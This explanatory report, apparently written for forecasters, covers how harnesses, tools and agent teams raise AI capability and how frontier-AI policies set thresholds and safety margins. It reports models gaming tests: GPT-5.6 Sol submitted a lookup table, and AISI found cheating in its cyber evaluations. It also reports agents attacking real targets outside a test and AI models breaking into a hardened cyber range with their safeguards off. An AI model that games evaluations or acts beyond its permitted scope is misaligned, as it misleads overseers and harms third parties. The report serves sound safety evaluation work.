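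The gain was smaller for a stronger model. Five builders who worked with both models raised GPT-5.4-mini from 0.488 to 0.750 (an odds ratio of 3.1) and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.761 to 0.871 (an odds ratio of 2.1). Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, and the harness made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark.

An unchanged model scored higher when the builder was better, as with the AI-written harnesses for GPT-4.1 nano. It is unclear how far this extends, because the builders had labelled examples of exactly the questions they would face, and theory-of-mind benchmarks contain regular patterns that code can exploit. An office assistant has neither advantage on most of its work.

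### General models and biological tools

Biology has the best-developed specialist models, and general models have started to take over some of their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

The first laboratory experiment combined general and specialist models. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to five targets, then specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The same news report gives a rate of 19% for the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model that designs protein shapes. The two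 rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

In the second experiment, the models redesigned parts of antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound (70%), and of 272 redesigned antibody fragments, 179 still bound (66%). These rates are probably higher because the work began with proteins that already bound.

The 10.9% success rate is for the whole system. A weak shape might have failed despite a good sequence, or a good shape might have failed because a specialist model gave it a poor sequence. Selecting which candidates to test also raises the rate by an unknown amount. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to send RFdiffusion's shapes through the same later steps and compare the results. Without that comparison, a forecaster can't tell whether the next improvement will come from a better GPT or from better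 specialist models.

A general model may also replace a specialist model. 凤凰网科技 reports that 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria on MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, compared with 27.8% for the specialist model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. If laboratory tests confirm the lead, the forecast for this step should use the general model's trend instead of the specialist's.

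A general model can also build the specialist tool it needs. *ReproBAIT*, by Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested this in October 2026 by having four models try to rebuild three biological AI tools from published descriptions. The models had training data, no internet access and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each model made three attempts with only the abstract of the tool's paper and three with the full text. The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one measure, as a percentage of the released tool's.

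| Tool | Highest average for any model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 101.6% | All four models about matched it |
| ProteinMPNN, which proposes sequences for a protein shape | 109.5% | Claude Opus 5 matched it |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 22.8%, leaving out lookup tables | No model rebuilt it |

A rebuilt tool can score above 100% without being a better tool, because the agents worked to maximise that one measure, and each measure covers only part of what the tool does. The attempts cost about $13 to $31 each on average.

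GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on RFdiffusion3 averaged near 100%, but it had submitted a lookup table of known structures. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had earlier found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological tools. Testers who look only at the score could easily credit a model with a tool it didn't build.

The failures on RFdiffusion3 may be due more to the time limit than to the models. The tool's own released training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours without adjusting it to the shorter time. On ProteinMPNN, the released code reached 89%, less than Opus 5 did. Recall may have helped the models there, since an automated check found signs of remembered details in 17 of the 24 attempts.

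These results weaken the common assumption that a restricted tool's contribution is zero for anyone its developer refuses. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that rebuilding a closed tool from public information may undermine access controls. Where a tool can be rebuilt this way, its rate depends partly on how good general models are at building tools, so the two trends in the formula are no longer separate.

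### Teams of agents

When a model directs copies of itself, a better model improves every member of the team. It is still unclear how much the team adds to what one agent could do with the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total number of steps. The table shows scores for five of the benchmarks, averaged over models.

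| Benchmark | Single agent | Weakest team | Strongest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 66% |

The relative change ranged from a gain of 81% to a loss of 70%, and averaged about zero. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams of agents split this work into artificial jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages.

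Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If that holds, better models will make teams less useful on any fixed benchmark. I would treat the threshold as a rough guide, because their own results include exceptions. One kind of team gained on WorkBench, where a single agent already scored 63%. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34%, but the best reported team gained less than a point and a team with a coordinator fell to 28%. Their full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing an arrangement than for forecasting how well it will do.

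They also report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. Those figures come from an analysis of the tokens in transcripts. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, so multiplying a single agent's failure rate by 17 would greatly overestimate a team's.

Many reported gains from teams of AI agents come from extra attempts at the problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *More Agents, More Samples, or More Thinking?*, re-examined nine studies of agent teams. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the answers. In one of the studies, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among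 five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five answers without debate 74.7%. The vote also cost less than the debate.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents sometimes abandon correct answers. Suppose each round of discussion turns a share *u* of wrong answers into right ones and a share *v* of right answers into wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion then lowers accuracy whenever it starts above

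*u*/(*u* + *v*)

If *u* is 20% and *v* is 10%, the break-even point is 67%. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, and a team that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Debate could therefore become harmful when the model improves. But a better model may also change its correct answers less often, which would lower *v* and raise the break-even point, so the forecaster has to measure both rates again for each new model.

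*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about questions that require several linked facts. With equal budgets for reasoning, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team across three model families, except when it could no longer make good use of a long context. This suggests that teams are useful when there is more material than one agent can handle. When every agent has the same evidence, talking to each other can't add information, though it can still use more computation.

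Larger teams of agents also use more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but the total rose with every increase in team size. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because this measurement covers only token use, not the quality of the applications, and all the agents ran on one older model, Kimi K2.

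Comparisons at equal budgets show whether teamwork is an efficient use of computing, but not what a team could do with 50 times a single agent's budget or how much sooner it could finish. Forecasting what a well-funded group will achieve requires runs at that larger budget, with repeated attempts by one agent as the baseline.

### Making the forecast

1. List every model in the system, with its exact version, its budget and who can replace it. Include any model that wrote the harness, and any model that a tool's provider runs out of sight.
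2. Forecast each one on the job it does in the system. For a tool, this means testing it on the requests that the director actually sends, which may be harder or messier than the tool's own benchmark.
3. Run the whole system and compare its score with the product of the separate rates. The ratio between them is an estimate of the link, which covers shared errors, checking, retrying and misunderstandings.
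4. Apply the link to the forecasts for the components, and keep the result below any limit that a single step imposes.
5. Test the system again when any component changes.

The third step works best with two versions of a component. Suppose the system from the first example, with rates of 80% and 50%, actually solves 46% of tasks. The product is 40%, so the link is 46/40, or 1.15, probably because the director notices some failures and tries again. With the better tool, at 75%, the product is 60% and the system solves 65%. The link falls to 1.08 because a better tool leaves fewer failures to fix. If the next director is expected to reach 90% and uses the better tool, the product is 67.5% and the forecast is about 73%. The older link of 1.15 would have given 78%.

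The forecaster needs to re-estimate the link when the director changes, even if the tool stays the same, because the new director may write different requests or check results less carefully. The old link is least reliable for teams of copies of one model, since a new release changes every component at once. The forecaster should run the new model alone and as a team before extending either trend.

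A company's safety policy may set its own triggers for re-testing, but a forecaster can't respond to an unannounced replacement without first detecting it. Running a fixed set of tasks through each outside tool every week can reveal one. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, two weekly scores have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the results task by task can detect smaller changes. When the score moves, the forecaster should treat the date as a break in the data and re-estimate the tool's rate and the link from later runs.

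## Using the forecast to set risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections, such as tighter security around a model's weights or stricter filters on requests. Most thresholds describe what people could do with an AI system, so a forecaster should compare them with the score of the system with tools, not the score of the underlying model. Developers also need a *safety margin*, a gap between the measured score and the threshold that allows for error and later gains.

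### What the current rules require

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a policy built on such thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that providers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

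Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers aim to account for tools by assessing the systems people will probably build with a model, using suitable harnesses, computing budgets and other additions. Google also sets an *alert threshold* for each critical level of ability, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate what someone determined to misuse a model could get out of it. They use a version that rarely refuses requests, in the best harnesses available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because harnesses keep improving. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

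In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic explains that it can't yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

| | System tested | Elicitation effort | Margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not fixed in advance | No set amount | No number | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a significantly more capable model comes out |
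| Google | Systems that people will probably build with the model | Suited to each threat | An alert threshold for each critical level | When a new version is materially more capable, or when progress speeds up |
| OpenAI | A version with few refusals, in the best available harness | The high end of what misusers could manage | No number, but the result counts as a lower bound | For new frontier models, and for significant changes in how people can use an old one |
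| EU code | The model with the harness and tools it will probably have in use | At least as much as the relevant misusers could manage | Required, but the provider chooses the size | After material changes, including new tools, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

The hardest case for these rules is an old model that becomes more capable because someone outside the company builds a better harness. Google's main trigger is a new version of the model, so Google would have to notice this improvement through its monitoring after release. Anthropic's regular reports cover every model it offers to the public, so they should capture the improvement within about six months. The EU code fits this case best because it lists access to additional tools as a reason to update an assessment, but a provider can respond only to harnesses it knows about.

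Some thresholds need a different comparison. Google doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence for that threshold. One way models can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is by being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Stating the cost limit avoids the scoring disputes that an unstated budget causes.

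A forecaster should also check what the developer has committed to do when a model crosses a threshold. In early versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

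### How large the margin should be

Anthropic used to require testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It dropped both rules in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests had left out basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers.

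The sixfold buffer was probably too small to cover new tools. Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the buffer left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth a factor of more than five. They proposed a different kind of *safety buffer*, in which a developer would start protections while the model was still far enough below the dangerous level to leave room for the enhancements people were likely to find later.

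METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 suggests a smaller margin. If the threshold were 50%, a system at 30% would stay below it even after gaining 16 points, the top of METR's interval. But the same system would reach 61% if its odds of success were multiplied by 3.6, the odds ratio from OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 settings, and 67% if they were multiplied by 4.8, the ratio from Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. A single margin for every model would therefore be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

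Some developers have acted without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out provides a safety margin without requiring a precise forecast. Its weakness is that "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another.

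### Choosing a reference system

A *reference system* is the tool-equipped system that testers use to represent what a plausible misuser could put together. Its description should cover model access, the harness, the tools, the budget and the skill of the person running it.

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show why one reference system isn't enough. One threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, who want to produce a known type of weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that is developing a new type.

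For the first group, a sensible reference system might be the model in a popular public harness, with ordinary web and coding tools and a budget of a few hundred dollars. The well-resourced team could write its own harness, retrain an open model and add specialist biological models, perhaps including restricted ones it has rebuilt.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, the reference system should include retraining, because a test of the model as published would not show what further training could restore. The AI Security Institute studied open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it in some cases.

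Testers can't always give a reference system everything a misuser would have. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

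If a test leaves out a tool that misusers already have, a forecaster should adjust the measured score for the missing tool before adding any later gains.

### A worked decision

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the reference system and write down its full description.
2. Measure its success rate on tasks that represent the threshold.
3. Add a distribution of the gains that people may find later.
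4. Add the error in the measurement and the forecast.
5. Calculate the chance of reaching the threshold during the period that the decision covers, and compare it with the chance the developer is willing to accept.
6. Set a date for the next test, and list the events that would bring it forward.

The numbers in this example are invented. The threshold is 50% success on 100 tasks. The reference system scores 30%, which is odds of 0.43, so it will reach the threshold if later improvements multiply those odds by 2.33. The forecaster has studied the histories of older models and simplified the possible gains over the next year to four cases.

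| Later odds ratio | Chance of this gain | Score after a year | Chance of crossing, allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25% | 34% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 39% | 13% |
| 2.25 | 30% | 49% | 46% |
| 4 | 10% | 63% | 91% |

If the measured score and the gains were exact, only the largest gain would take the system past 50%, so the chance of crossing would be 10%. But the score comes from only 100 tasks, which gives it a standard error of about 0.22 in log-odds. The forecaster allows another 0.33 for the ways in which misusers' systems may differ from the reference system. Together these make

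√(0.22² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.4

With a gain of 2.25, the expected score is 49%, which is 0.04 below the threshold in log-odds. An error of 0.4 is ten times that distance, so the system crosses the threshold in nearly half of such cases. Weighting the last column by the chance of each gain gives an overall 29% chance of crossing. Ignoring error would have given about a third of that figure.

The year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores examined earlier had a typical error of 0.67. Using that error here would raise the chance to 35%, but that error is probably too large for this case because those forecasts also involved predicting new models.

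Gains build up over time, so the chance of crossing depends on how long the decision has to hold. The next table assumes they follow the flattening curve used earlier for improvements after release. Its last column gives the highest measured score at which the chance of crossing is no more than 10%. A developer could use that score as an alert threshold.

| Period the decision covers | Chance of crossing from 30% | Highest score for a 10% limit |
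|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% | 32% |
| 6 months | 16% | 27% |
| 12 months | 29% | 22% |
| No end | 41% | 17% |

Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of crossing the threshold without stronger protections. It can offer the model through its own service for three months and then test again. It can't publish the weights, because nobody can recall them and the decision would have to cover every later improvement. The 41% estimate is probably too low for open weights, since anyone with a copy can also retrain the model.

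With the same measurements, a developer that accepted a 20% chance could wait six months before testing again. One that accepted only 5% would need stronger protections from the day of release. The forecast can't settle which limit is right. A rough rule is to add protections when

chance of crossing × expected harm from an unprotected crossing > cost of the protections

The limit is 10% if the expected harm is ten times the cost, and 1% if it is 100 times the cost. With a 1% limit, this model would need protections immediately, because measurement error alone gives it about a 2% chance of being over the threshold today. For the worst harms, nobody can estimate the ratio of harm to cost well, and choosing the limit is largely a judgement about how much risk a company may impose on other people.

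A developer that releases a model through its own service can later restrict or withdraw it, but can't undo an attack or take back information that a user has saved. The limit for a hosted model should therefore be lower when one successful misuse would do most of the harm.

### Setting the re-test date

The forecast has to cover the time needed to test and respond, as well as the wait before the next test. Suppose testing takes one month and adding protections takes another. If the developer starts the next test after three months, the model will be available without the stronger protections for five months. The chance of crossing the threshold in that time is about 13%, which is over the 10% limit. The developer could start the test earlier, or prepare the protections in advance so it can turn them on within days.

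Some events should bring the test forward:

- Someone runs the same model in a new harness and scores higher than the forecast for that date.
- The developer starts to offer retraining, adds a powerful tool or raises the limit on tokens.
- A fall in prices lets the same misuser afford many more attempts.
- The weights leak, or the developer's internal harness does.
- Another AI model inside the reference system changes.
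- An investigation of real misuse finds a tool or method that the test left out.

Each trigger should include a number where possible. In the example, the expected score with a gain of 2.25 is 37% after three months. A developer could decide in advance to run the full test as soon as any public system that uses the same model reaches that score, instead of arguing about the result after it appears.

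### The December 2026 cyber range test

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated workstation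 for administrators.

The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. They could reach the company's network but had no login for it. Their goal was to take administrative control of the research section by recovering the stored, scrambled password of its main administrator account. The institute gave them this goal but no plan for reaching it. They ran experiments on the network's services and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

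| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Several things made the models' task easier than a real attack on a well-defended company:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
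- A group of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. It included Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

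Other conditions made the task harder, or at least left out help that an attacker could have. The models had no internet access or human guidance, and the institute thinks better harnesses or larger budgets could improve the results. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

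The test is good evidence for a threshold based on whether a model *can* do something. A model meets one of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" cyber ability, its highest level, if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, and the institute concluded that its results support the rating. The router mistake weakens the evidence for the "start to finish" part, because the models skipped some of the work of getting in. Their success at moving through the protected network and taking it over is still strong evidence for the rest.

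The evidence is much weaker for a threshold based on how often a model succeeds. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would mean a success rate above 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs had the same router mistake and missing defences. A threshold such as "succeeds against half of well-defended companies" would require tests on many different networks, and more runs on this one would add little.

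The institute also tested the models without safeguards, so its results don't measure what an ordinary user could do. The test best matches a reference system used by someone who has stolen the weights or found a reliable way around the safeguards. The median cost was $168, so such a person would need little money. To measure what someone with an ordinary account could do, testers would have to repeat the attack with the safeguards on and include attempts to get around them.

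The older model's failures may be the most useful result for forecasters. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. A margin based on success rates would have given no warning of this change, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding. The institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

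Scores for partial progress, such as how many machines the model controls when it stops, would help, as would a series of increasingly difficult ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive as saying it had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The institute plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which will separate the difficulty of getting in from that of taking over.

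### Disputes over margins, tools and access

Safety margins restrict some models that would never have become dangerous. In the worked example, the developer can't publish the weights even though the model has a 59% chance of never reaching the threshold. For a model right at the 10% limit, the restriction would prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. Much of the harm would fall on researchers, small companies and people who can't afford a hosted service.

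This objection is more serious for some protections than for others. Closer monitoring has little effect on harmless users, while a filter that blocks ordinary biology questions can make the system much less useful to them. Google partly addresses this with *tracked capability levels*, which lie below some of the critical levels and call for proportionate protections. More accurate tests also allow smaller margins. In the example, halving the error would raise the highest acceptable score for a three-month decision from 32% to 37%.

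Google can also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if further analysis finds that the model is still far from the critical level. This avoids needless restrictions, but a developer under commercial pressure could use the same rule to raise the threshold each time a model reached it. That would be harder if the developer had stated in advance what evidence would justify a change.

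Testers can publish two scores, one for an ordinary misuser and one for a well-resourced team, so that each threshold has a suitable comparison. Critics argue that tests with every available tool overstate real misuse, because few criminals have a harness as good as an expert team's and real companies may have people watching their networks. This is a good argument against using one very powerful reference system for every threshold. It is weaker when a single capable group could cause very large harm, because the ability of the strongest plausible misuser then matters much more than that of the average one.

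More tools may also inflate a model's score by giving it more ways to cheat, without improving the ability being tested. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts before they count a success towards a threshold.

Tests with few tools, by contrast, understate a model's ability, as do tests with a low limit on computing. The institute has found that raising that limit also changes how fast frontier models seem to improve. Testers fairly point out that they can't try every tool and budget, and that some realistic tools are dangerous to test with. But these constraints don't make a low score more reassuring, so a limited test calls for a wider margin.

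Others would limit tools and access instead of models. Restricting a model that can find security flaws for everyone also takes it away from the people who fix them. OpenAI partly follows this approach. It offers a version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of approved security users and monitors how they use it. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

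Access limits work best when the tool is scarce and somebody controls it, as with a laboratory or a company's internal systems. They do little when the tool is one that every attacker already has, such as a command line or a browser. They also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so they can't replace a threshold for publishing weights or for protecting them against theft.

Even when access limits on one company's model work, they may delay misuse for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, people who want to misuse the cyber abilities of a closed model released today could have an open model of similar strength by the middle of 2027,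 and they could run it without an account that a company could restrict.
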